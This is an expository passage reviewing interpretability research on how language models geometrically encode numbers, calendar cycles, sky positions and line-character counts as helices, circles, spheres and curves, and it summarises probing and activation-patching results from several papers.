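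They also examined why a model might not simply add along the line. They fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997, and counted a sum as correct if adding two positions on the line gave a point closest to the right answer. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20 percent of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80 percent. The method's low accuracy is less surprising given that an R² of 0.997 over this range still leaves a typical error of about 1.6. If the errors of the two numbers are independent and follow a bell curve, the sum of their positions falls within half a unit of the right answer only about 18 percent of the time.

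### The neurons that do the adding

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for the two numbers to the final position in the prompt. The neurons of layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark left about 1 percent of the neurons unchanged and fixed the rest at their average activations, the model still got 80 percent of the test problems right. But they couldn't find the step that multiplies sines and cosines. The evidence for the helix of the sum was weaker in Llama, which they suspect uses a modified algorithm.

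Each neuron in Llama computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other, so it can form products directly. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the layer, that write the sum. Switching off these neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent. Keeping them and switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 percent.

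These neurons fall into groups that handle the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. In questions about the time of day, one neuron's first factor is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second factor is active when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, so their product responds to that combination of remainders. In plain addition, both factors of every neuron respond to both numbers, which makes the mechanism harder to follow.

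The period-2 group has only two neurons. On questions about months, switching them off moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. This is direct evidence that the small circles refine the rough answer from the large ones.

### Slow waves, fast waves and digits

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar division of labour in GPT-2-XL, which they fine-tuned to add numbers up to 260 with 99.7 percent accuracy (*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*). They split the outputs of its layers into slow waves (periods longer than about 10) and fast waves, and removed one kind at a time.

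Removing the slow waves from the neuron layers lowered accuracy to 36 percent. The wrong answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Removing the fast waves from the attention layers lowered accuracy to 78 percent, with errors smaller than 6. The slow waves gave the approximate size of the answer, and the fast waves determined the exact number within that range. In GPT-2-XL the attention layers do most of the exact computation, but in GPT-J and Llama neurons compute the sum, so only the split between rough and exact computation seems common to all these models.

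A rival description is that models encode the digits separately. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) trained circular probes, each of which reads one digit as an angle, on numbers up to 2,000. The probes recovered every digit of a new number 91 percent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, accuracy was no higher than about 20 percent. A probe that put the whole number on one large circle was right less than 1 percent of the time.

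A probe for the tens digit would succeed whether the model stored that digit separately or stored a smooth wave of period 100, as long as the noise was small. On the period-100 circle, the numbers 30 to 39 lie between 108 and 140.4 degrees, all within 16.2 degrees of the middle of that range. The middles of the ranges for successive tens digits are 36 degrees apart, so a probe can recover the tens digit by rotating the circle slightly and rounding to the nearest digit.

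Later tests mostly confirm that periodic probes work well. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) used them on a Gemma model, which splits every number into single digits, and found circular arrangements of digits in the deeper layers, where linear probes did poorly. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) decoded number embeddings almost perfectly with a probe built from sine waves, though the embeddings of OLMo 2 32B deviate from the wave pattern. In other models, adjusting imprecise embeddings to fit the waves more closely improved arithmetic. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) applied the sine-wave probe to numbers in ordinary sentences, at every layer of six models.

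### Is the line logarithmic?

People often judge quantities on a roughly logarithmic scale, and some researchers think language models represent them this way too. But such a scale suits multiplication better than addition.

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, compared the gaps between the representations of successive powers of ten in six models. These gaps grow by a factor of ten on an ordinary number line and are equal, a factor of one, on a logarithmic line. Along the direction of greatest variation, the factor was between 0.54 and 1.33, so the spacing was close to logarithmic or even more compressed. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the numbers were barely in order along this direction.

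AlQuabeh and colleagues also used partial least squares, which chooses a direction using the true values. They conclude that this method does not detect the compression, but their results suggest that it does, because the growth factor was below 5 in five of the six models, well short of 10. A factor of 2, for example, means that position grows roughly as the cube root of the number.

The number of digits complicates these results, since each power of ten has one more digit than the last. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues used strings of random letters of the same lengths as the numbers. In Pythia and Mistral, these strings also formed a well-ordered, compressed line, although they have no numerical size. At least part of the effect in those models may therefore come from length.

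Cacioli (2026) addressed this problem in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, using 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in short sentences. In the second half of the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a logarithmic scale fitted the distances between activation vectors better than a linear one in every case. The same was true of durations and physical distances. The logarithm of the number explained 55 to 63 percent of the variation in distances between vectors, while the number of digits explained only 8 to 15 percent.

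Cacioli argues that linear probes succeed on a logarithmic code because a short stretch of it is nearly straight. This explanation works for numbers between 900 and 1,000, but not for Kantamneni and Tegmark's line from 0 to 99, because a logarithmic scale would put 10 halfway between 1 and 100. Both results may be right, since Kantamneni and Tegmark examined an early layer of GPT-J and Cacioli examined later layers of other models. The evidence for logarithmic compression is good across several orders of magnitude but weak for two-digit numbers.

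A plausible cause of the line's logarithmic spacing is that small numbers are much more common in text, so a model benefits from distinguishing them more finely. In 500,000 web documents, Cacioli found that the frequency of a whole number n falls roughly as n to the power −0.77. But the model may rely on this line less than its clear shape suggests. In early layers, shifting activations along the line affected number comparisons 4.1 times as much as shifting them in random directions. In later layers, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2.

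Some engineers now build both the line and the circles into number encoders. The one in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) combines circles whose periods are powers of ten with a term computed from the logarithm of the number's size.

### How tokenisation and training change the code

Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 appear in almost every model trained on text, but they don't guarantee that a linear probe can read a number's last digit. *Convergent Evolution* found these waves even in a plain list of how often each number occurs in the training text. It also trained linear probes for the last digit on the number embeddings of models with about 300 million parameters, all trained on the same 10 billion tokens. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100, the probe scored 85 on a transformer. The probe did no better than guessing on an LSTM, an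 older type of network, although the LSTM's period-10 wave was stronger. The LSTM's embeddings of numbers with the same last digit differed so much in other ways that they overlapped with the embeddings of numbers with other last digits.

The usable code depends on the contexts in which numbers appear. When the researchers swapped the numbers in each training text for those of another text, the transformer's score fell from 85 to 29. When they replaced every number with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared overall, the score fell to chance, though the waves remained in both cases.

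The tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, matters most when a model learns only arithmetic. The researchers trained transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to nine digits, cut into tokens of up to three digits. Each token of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a possible carry, and the models learned nearly perfect codes for remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10. When every number and answer was a single token, the sums did not wrap around in this way. The probes then stayed near chance, and the waves varied with the training method and the random starting weights. The base also matters, since training on base-15 addition produced codes for remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15.

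Zhou and colleagues' results fit this. GPT-2-XL trained from scratch on single-token addition had no fast waves and made frequent off-by-one errors. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached 54 percent accuracy when trained from scratch, but 100 percent when the researchers gave it number embeddings from a model trained on text.

Tokenisation seems to matter less after training on text. Levy and Geva's probes worked equally well on Llama 3, which has a single token for every number up to 999, and Mistral, which splits numbers into digits. Fine-tuning can also make an existing encoding more precise. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that fine-tuning brought the waves in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B closer to perfect circles.

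### Pushing along the line alone

Suppose a model encodes 37 on a helix, and we add enough of the line's direction to increase the value on the line by 1. The line now represents 38, but all the circles still represent 37. Since the circles determine the exact digits, the model should still answer 37. Adding 10 along the line creates a worse conflict, because the line then represents 47 while the period-100 circle still represents 37. Only adding 100 is consistent with the circles, which have the same position for 37 and 137.

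To change 37 into 38, we would also have to rotate the four circles by 180, 72, 36 and 3.6 degrees. No fixed steering vector does this for every number. On the period-10 circle, for example, adding (0.62, 0) changes 7 into 8 but changes 3 into 2.

In experiments, the line mainly controls a number's rough size. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) pushed activations along the direction of a linear probe for the answer and made the model give a larger number up to 73 percent of the time. Any larger number counted as a success. When Levy and Geva adapted this method to aim for a specific number, it succeeded less than 1 percent of the time.

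Changing a circle worked better. Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to it modulo 10. Moving the tens digit, for example, should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 10 to 15 percent of the time, and about half of its answers were exact or close. They suggest that the model may hold other representations of the number, or that some information may have moved on before the layer they edited.

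Feucht and colleagues changed the angles on several circles at once to match a new sum, and Llama's answers shifted towards it. But they had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Enlarging a circle doesn't change the number it encodes, so the extra size presumably helped it outweigh other information about the original sum. Because the circles had to be enlarged, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the same research, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

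## Days, months and the night sky: circles and spheres

Language models use circles to add numbers, even though numbers don't repeat. Days of the week and months of the year do repeat, and *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that language models place them around circles in calendar order. Engels and colleagues also found that moving a model's activations around such a circle changes its answers to calendar questions. Later work suggests where the circles come from and shows that a model can have a calendar circle without using it for calendar arithmetic.

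### Finding circles with a sparse autoencoder

Engels and colleagues didn't choose which concepts to look for in advance, but grouped directions learned by sparse autoencoders that had high cosine similarity to one another. For each group, they rebuilt the activation vectors from that group's directions alone and looked at the shape of the resulting cloud of points.

This works because a sparse autoencoder can do better by learning many directions spread around a circle than by learning two that span its plane. Training penalises each extra active direction, and almost every point would need both of the spanning directions, whereas one nearby direction is almost enough when there are many around the circle. Neighbouring directions have high cosine similarity, so they end up in the same group.

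In GPT-2 small, the method found days, months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, it found days and months. The circle usually appeared in the second and third directions of greatest variation. The first direction corresponded to intensity, which set the circle's radius, so the shape resembled a cone.

### Features that do not split

Two unrelated features could also fill a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for whether a circle is a single feature. They define a feature as reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into parts a and b that meet either of these conditions:

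- Independence: knowing a tells us nothing about b, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
- Mixture: some of the points vary only in a, with b at zero, and don't overlap with the rest. Their example is a code with a separate direction for each breed of dog.

A feature that no rotation and shift can split in either way is irreducible. Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores:

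S(f) = min I(a; b)

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

The separability index S is the smallest mutual information I between a and b under any rotation, where mutual information measures how much can be learned about one from the other. The mixture index M is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow straight band. The vector v and the constant c set the band's direction and position, and ε sets its width relative to the spread of the points (ε is 0.1 in the tests). An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

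For seven days evenly spaced on a circle, S is high because one coordinate determines the other except for its sign, however we rotate the axes. No band with ε = 0.1 can contain more than two days, so M is 2/7, or about 0.29. If instead two features never occur together and each is active half the time along its own axis, then each is zero for half the points, so M is at least 0.5.

Among 1,000 groups of directions in GPT-2, the days ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th by S × (1 − M). Another way of combining the scores put the months 105th. The scores help find candidates but don't give a sharp boundary. They also depend on the data. For example, latitude and longitude aren't quite independent in a list of real places, because land is unevenly distributed. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind, and don't know whether their method missed some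 or models have few.

### Two days from Monday

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The prompts covered every starting point and every interval up to a full cycle, for a total of 49 about days and 144 about months.

| Model | Days correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
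| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 of the day problems and 12 of the month problems right, so GPT-2 has the circular representations but can't do the task. Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing when the same problems were written as modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

Engels and colleagues then changed the starting day inside Llama and Mistral. They took the activations at the day's name, kept the five directions of greatest variation, and fitted a linear probe to predict the day's position on a circle, (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)) for day number α. They moved the activations to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the activations to their average over all the questions. In "two days from Monday", moving Monday to Friday's point should change the answer from Wednesday to Sunday. They did the same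 for months with a circle of twelve points.

They compared this to replacing the whole activation vector with the one from a question about the other day, replacing only the five directions, and replacing the whole vector with its average. In early layers, moving the point on the circle affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector, and usually more than replacing the five directions. The comparison with the five directions is uneven because that method left the rest of the vector unchanged, and the rest may still have contained information about the original day. The comparison with the whole vector is more impressive because two numbers, calculated only from the name of the new day, did nearly as much as the thousands of numbers in a real activation vector.

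In Mistral, Engels and colleagues also moved the activations to points inside and outside the circle, up to twice its radius from the center. The results suggest that the model reads the day from the angle, as it would with a periodic code.

A circle found by the sparse autoencoder also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, using it put the model's score for the new answer 2.01 above its score for the old one, compared with 2.58 for the circle fitted to the questions. When the researchers used both layer-8 circles in layer 6, the autoencoder's circle gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted one had almost no net effect. These results make it less likely that the probe imposed a circle on the data.

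The positions between the points for the seven days have a sensible meaning. Engels and colleagues checked this with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30 of Mistral, "very early" moved the activations towards the previous day and "very late" towards the next. The researchers didn't test whether the model uses these intermediate positions.

This evidence doesn't show that the model adds days by rotating the circle, as the small transformer trained on modular addition does. Feucht and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B adds this way, using questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found the circle at the name of the month throughout the layers. But at the final position, where the model combines the month with the interval, the circle for the answer appeared only around layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the two inputs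 at layer 18.

At layer 18, the model had computed an ordinary sum, 6 + 8 = 14. Patching the activations for "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February, the second month (14 − 12 = 2). Such patches gave the expected answer at least 40 percent of the time for months, days and hours. For months, they succeeded about as often as the model answered correctly without patching.

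Patching in the other direction also explained some of the model's mistakes. Llama often got questions like "twenty months after October" wrong. When Feucht and colleagues patched its activations from such questions into addition problems, it gave the correct sum 63 percent of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month, such as 30 into June.

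Llama-3.1-8B starts with a month on a circle, adds in base 10, and later puts the answer on a circle. Engels and colleagues' description of the circles as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks therefore now looks too strong for this model. The earlier interventions are still consistent with base-10 addition, because changing August to March at the start also changes the number that enters the sum. Feucht and colleagues didn't repeat the test on Mistral, which may work differently.

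### What "nonlinear" meant

Engels and colleagues first titled their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. That version started a discussion among researchers about whether a circle in a flat plane counts as nonlinear, and the final title uses "One-Dimensionally Linear" instead. Engels and colleagues now separate two claims that are both often called the linear representation hypothesis. They reject the claim that every feature lies along a single line, but accept that activation vectors are sums of a few features.

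The circles also meet Olah's two criteria for linearity, at least approximately. A model can add a circle to its other features, and because of the cone shape, the representation of Monday lies further out in the same direction when Monday is more strongly present.

But a single direction separates the days poorly. If Monday is at angle zero, the horizontal coordinate is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. Tilting the direction slightly gives every day a different value, but the order becomes Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. Even with the best tilt, some days are only 0.19 apart, compared with at least 0.87 in the plane, so it takes much less noise to confuse them.

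Identifying the day takes a plane, but each of the seven yes-or-no questions, such as "is it Monday?", needs only a direction and a threshold. For Monday, the horizontal direction works because that coordinate is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day. The dispute is therefore partly about what to count as the feature.

### Why the calendar forms a circle

GPT-2 can't do calendar arithmetic, so its circles must have another source. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces them to how often words occur near one another. The paper analyses word embedding methods such as word2vec, which learn only from these counts. Suppose a table lists how strongly each pair of words is associated, which is roughly the logarithm of the ratio between how often they occur together and how often they would by chance.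 Each main coordinate of the embeddings is an eigenvector of this table (a list of numbers that multiplication by the table only rescales) times the square root of its eigenvalue (the rescaling factor).

In Wikipedia, the association between two months depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Let C(d) be the association between months that are d steps apart, with n months in the cycle, so C(d) = C(−d). Multiplying the table by the list of values cos(2πk/n) gives, for month j,

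Σ C(d) cos(2π(j + d)/n)

= cos(2πj/n) Σ C(d) cos(2πd/n) − sin(2πj/n) Σ C(d) sin(2πd/n)

where each sum runs once around the cycle. The final sum is zero, because the terms for d and −d cancel. The result is therefore the original cosine list times a constant, λ = Σ C(d) cos(2πd/n). The same steps work for the sine list, with the same λ. Month j therefore has two coordinates proportional to

√λ cos(2πj/n) and √λ sin(2πj/n)

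which trace a circle. Waves that go around two or more times a year are eigenvectors too, each with its own λ. When association falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest wave has the largest λ, so the circle is the most visible part of the shape.

Suppose each of the four seasons has an association of 4 with itself, 2 with its neighbours and 1 with the opposite season. The wave that goes around once a year has λ = 4 + 0 − 1 + 0 = 3, and the wave that goes around twice has λ = 4 − 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. After scaling, the first wave places the seasons on a circle of radius 1.22, and the second moves winter and summer 0.5 above its plane and spring and autumn 0.5 below. So the theory predicts a loop that bends out of the plane.

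Years don't wrap around, so the same approach gives waves that form an open curve instead of a closed loop. A weighted sum of enough such waves can closely approximate a straight line, which is why a linear probe can recover the year. Karkada and colleagues calculate that, for a sequence such as years, the probe's squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of main coordinates it uses. For a map, the error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. This could explain why the probes that Gurnee and Tegmark fitted to dates and places were accurate, even if the model had learned only waves, with no separate axis for the year or the latitude.

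Karkada and colleagues found that the months still form a circle in the right order after all associations between months are removed. They used a table of 25,000 Wikipedia words and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, and left out "May", which has other meanings. The circle remains because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite, so December ends up near other winter words even without a direct link to January. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

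The proofs cover only word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. The predicted shapes match those in larger language models quite well, but the theory doesn't explain how those models use context. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes rounder as the activations pass through the layers.

### Bent loops and uneven years

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, looked at Engels and colleagues' circles in three dimensions instead of two. The loops for days and months in Mistral bent out of the plane, as the example of the seasons suggests.

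Modell and colleagues think bending may be useful because it lets a weighted sum compute more functions of the feature. In a flat circle of seasons, for example, no weighted sum can separate winter and summer from spring and autumn. This is the same exclusive-or problem as reading the colour of an Othello disc from whose turn it is. Once the loop bends, a weighted sum can separate the two pairs of seasons by their height above or below the plane. This idea is compatible with the explanation from word counts, since a model can use a shape that it learned for other reasons.

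Modell and colleagues also give a more general account of feature manifolds, in which a feature is a set of possible values with a distance between them, such as the days of the year with the number of days separating two dates. If each value has its own direction and the correspondence is continuous, the directions must form a shape of the same type, so a cycle gives a loop and an interval gives a curve. This does not determine the shape's proportions. But if the cosine similarity between the directions of nearby values also depends only on the distance between those values, and falls as that distance grows, they prove that lengths along the manifold are proportional to distances between values, however much the manifold bends.

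They tested this by estimating distances along the manifold from chains of neighbouring points. In an OpenAI text-embedding model, distances between dates of the year correlated at 0.97 with distances along the loop. The evidence for colours arranged by hue was weaker.

The years in GPT-2 were in almost perfect order along their curve, but recent years were further apart. Modell and colleagues found a much better match, with a correlation of 0.99, when they measured distance by the logarithm of (2019 − year), using 2019 because GPT-2 came out that year. On that scale, 1989 and 1999 are log(30/20) apart, 4.6 times the distance between 1900 and 1910. They chose this scale after ordinary distance had failed, so it needs testing on models from other years. If it holds up, Karkada and colleagues' assumption that only the gap between two years matters can't be exactly right for GPT-2.

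### A sphere of stars

Places in the night sky lie on a sphere, so by the same reasoning a model might arrange them on one. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for this sphere in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used 188 objects: 85 bright stars, the 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences that never mention coordinates but are about the object's neighbours, such as "on star charts X sits beside".

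They took a few of the main directions of variation in the residual stream, usually eight, and fitted a linear probe for an object's three coordinates on a unit sphere. They tested each probe on an object left out of the fitting. At the best layers of six models, the probes explained 65 to 85 percent of the variance, and the median error was 12 to 21 degrees, about the radius of a typical constellation. Random guesses would typically be off by 90 degrees.

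The probe did poorly on the seventh model, gpt-oss-120b. But when asked directly for coordinates and allowed to reason, it placed over 70 percent of the objects within one degree of their true positions. A model can evidently locate most of the objects accurately without having a clear sphere in its main directions of variation.

In the eight main directions, Berdnikov and Liokumovich found no sign of a coordinate that jumps where the left and right edges of a star chart would meet. A flat chart, which could have produced some of the same results, would need such a coordinate. They also checked whether the models store the stars' positions in three-dimensional space, but distance from the centre of the sphere had no consistent relation to a star's distance from Earth. They consider the sphere the first known curved feature manifold with more than one dimension that isn't a product of simpler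 ones.

The sphere depends heavily on the wording. It almost vanished from the eight main directions when the sentences were about an object's age, name or discovery. Berdnikov and Liokumovich chose sentences about neighbours in the night sky because those gave clearer results. They didn't change any activations, so it isn't known whether the models use the sphere.

They leave open how well word counts explain it. The mathematics would fit, because if association depended only on the angle between two evenly distributed objects, the slowest waves would be the three coordinates of the sphere, just as they are a cosine and a sine on a circle. Sentences about neighbours would also be a good way to bring out such associations.

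### A circle made of twelve features

The yes-or-no questions about the days suggest another description, in which a model has a separate feature for each month and the circle results from how these features overlap. Peng and colleagues argue for this description in their theory of atomic features, which treats each activation vector as a sum of fixed directions with non-negative coefficients.

Researchers gave the embedding model gemini-embedding-2 all 366 dates, such as "February 29", and selected twelve month-related features from a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 directions. They then kept only the twelve coefficients for each date, without the directions. Plotted along their main axes of variation, these coefficients still formed a loop. Eight colour features likewise produced a curved arrangement of 374 colours.

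The seasons show how this can happen. Give each season its own perpendicular direction, and suppose that it activates its own feature at 2 and its neighbours' at 1:

| Season | Coefficients | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Winter | (2, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, −1, 0) |
| Spring | (1, 2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, −1) |
| Summer | (0, 1, 2, 1) | (−1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Autumn | (1, 0, 1, 2) | (0, −1, 0, 1) |

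Winter and summer are now opposites, as are spring and autumn, and the two pairs are perpendicular. The four seasons lie at the corners of a square in a plane, although the code has four dimensions and none of its directions is circular. Without the overlap, all four would be equally far apart. The overlap depends only on distance around the cycle, so the earlier derivation also applies to the coefficients.

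The demonstration shows that correlated coefficients are enough to make a loop, but it's weaker evidence that real loops arise this way. Peng and colleagues chose the features, and which colours to include, after exploring the data. Also, Engels and colleagues' method found the circles in GPT-2 because the directions for related days or months were similar, whereas correlated coefficients alone would produce a loop even if the directions were perpendicular.

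Peng and colleagues theorize that such similarity arises when dictionaries are too small or too sparse and so mix several features into one direction. They have some evidence from features that respond to the first letters of words. The median cosine similarity between the directions of features for words beginning with "a" fell from 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 entries to 0.008 in one of 131,072. They didn't report the same comparison for features that represent months.

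The interventions on Mistral don't settle the question either. Moving the activations from Monday's point to Friday's could equally mean turning down a Monday feature and turning up a Friday one. "Very late on Monday" would then activate the Monday feature strongly and the Tuesday feature weakly, which would also put it between the two days on the circle.

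## Counting characters in a line: a scalar on a curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that a language model represents the number of characters so far in a line of text along a curve. Unlike months and days, which repeat and so suit a closed loop, this count rises until the line ends. They also worked out most of the steps by which the model uses the curve to determine where to end a line.

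Much of the text that models train on, such as source code, old emails and court rulings, has lines of limited width. To predict a line break, a model needs the number of characters in the line so far, the line width and the length of the next word. The input contains none of these numbers, only tokens that vary in length and aren't labeled with their lengths.

In one of the study's prompts, lines can be up to 50 characters wide, and the last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51, so the model should break the line first. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to 46 and fits.

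Gurnee and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on prose they rewrapped to line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

### Finding the count

The researchers' first attempts with probes and patching made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They had not yet distinguished the character count in the current line from the width of earlier lines, and they did not expect the model to store that width only at newline tokens.

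They then used a dictionary of 10 million features, learned by a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and traced which features influenced which others on the "aluminum" prompt. Of the features active at "called", one responds to counts of about 35 to 55, and another to counts of about 45 to 65. They searched for similar features and found ten, each active over its own range of counts. The ranges overlap, and they widen as the counts get larger.

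Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and needed six directions to capture 95 percent of the variation between the averages. In the first three directions the averages trace a curve like a helix, and in the other three the curve twists further. Although the curve is not straight, a linear probe early in the model recovers the count with an R² of 0.985, because some weighted sum of the six coordinates rises steadily along the curve.

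This helix differs from the one that models use for addition, whose circles repeat every 2, 5 or 10. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports that in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the curve turns about once in 155 characters in text with lines of up to 150. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* tested whether it would turn again in longer lines. In Llama-3.1-8B, a helix with this period explained 69 percent of the variance for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18 percent for counts from 20 to 300, because the curve did not turn a second time. The single turn therefore seems to reflect the range of counts that the researchers examined rather than a real period in the code.

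### Why bending separates neighbouring counts

Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve mainly by resolution, meaning how well the model can tell neighbouring counts apart. Suppose a model has to encode 150 counts in vectors of length 1 or less. If the counts are evenly spaced on a straight line from −1 to 1, neighbours are 2/149, or about 0.013, apart. A longer line would space them further apart, but normalisation would undo much of the gain. It rescales every vector to the same length, so a straight line of any length ends up covering at most half a circle.

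A full circle of radius 1 has room for gaps of 0.042. We can bend the code further by adding waves that go round more often. Let θ be the angle on the slowest circle, which grows by 2.4 degrees per character, and use five coordinates:

(1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5

Every vector still has length 1, but neighbours are now 0.059 apart, and adding a third wave increases the distance to 0.084. The last column below gives the share of counts that a nearest-point decoder would get exactly right if noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 were added in every direction.

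| Code for 150 counts | Dimensions | Gap between neighbours | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0.013 | 26% |
| Circle | 2 | 0.042 | 70% |
| Constant and two waves | 5 | 0.059 | 86% |
| Constant and three waves | 7 | 0.084 | 96% |

These closed loops put 150 next to 1, but the model's curve is open and avoids this. Both kinds of curve have an advantage over a straight line, because winding through several dimensions lets them be much longer without going further from the origin.

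The model doesn't seem to achieve this precision, at least at first. Gurnee and colleagues also trained probes to choose among the 150 counts, and after layer 1 these had a typical error of 5 characters. An R² of 0.985 implies about the same error for the linear probe, if the counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150. So errors in the model's own count may limit precision at that stage, and changing the shape of the code could not correct them. The representation becomes sharper over the next layers.

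### Ripples

Ideally, the vector for each count would be similar to those of nearby counts and perpendicular to all the others, but with 150 counts this requires far more than six dimensions. In a simplified model, Gurnee and colleagues arrange the counts in a loop and keep the five dimensions that best reproduce the ideal similarities. As with the months, similarity depends only on distance around the loop, so the best dimensions are the lowest-frequency waves.

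Leaving out the fast waves has a side effect. In the five-dimensional code above, which is what this method gives when the ideal similarity is confined to very close neighbours, counts separated by an angle θ have a cosine similarity of

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

This falls from 1 to −0.25 for counts 44 characters apart, then rises to 0.20 for counts 75 apart. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound "ringing" and found it in the model's average activation vectors, in the probes and in the directions of the ten features.

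They got the same pattern from a simulation with no waves built in. The simulation confines 100 points to a sphere in six-dimensional space, where each point attracts the six nearest points on either side in the sequence and repels the others. The points settle into a rippled loop. In three dimensions, the loop looks like the seam of a baseball and closely resembles the bent loops that Modell and colleagues found for colours and dates.

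Both models show that ripples are a good compromise for keeping neighbours similar and everything else apart. They don't show that training optimizes for this, and co-occurrence patterns in text can also produce bent curves.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* tests more directly whether the shape matters, by fine-tuning the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B to move the count towards an ideal shape without training the model on line breaks. The average error in the position of a break fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3 with a helix as the target, and to 8.4 with an evenly spaced line. A helix placed in random directions gave 10.6, and ordinary training on line breaks gave 4.6. The helix did best of the target shapes, but the line gave most of the same improvement. The comparison understates the curve's contribution, though, because the line target left all but one coordinate unchanged.

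### From a count to a line break

Claude 3.5 Haiku builds the count mostly with attention heads in its first two layers. A typical head attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The attention still on the newline therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line has. The head's output converts this token count into characters, at four or five per token, and adjusts for whether the tokens it attends to are short or long.

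The output of each important head in the first layer lies nearly on a straight line, but the heads respond to different distances from the newline, so the sum of their outputs is curved. The five main heads in this layer predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97.

At each newline, the model encodes the width of the line that just ended, on a curve like the one it uses for the character count. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

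Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads then compare the two curves. A head computes a query from the current activation vector and keys from earlier ones, and attends most to the positions whose keys have the largest dot product with the query. Before this step, the vectors for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. In a boundary head's query and key space, they found that this similarity rises to nearly 1 when the count is slightly smaller than the width. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is almost full.

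A single circle shows why one head can do this for every width. Suppose the head rotates the point for count i forward by five characters, or 12 degrees. Its dot product with the point for width k is then

cos(2.4° × (k − i − 5))

which is largest when five characters remain, whether the line is 40 or 140 characters wide. The peak is broad, since 20 remaining characters still give 0.81, but the faster waves of a more bent curve make it narrower.

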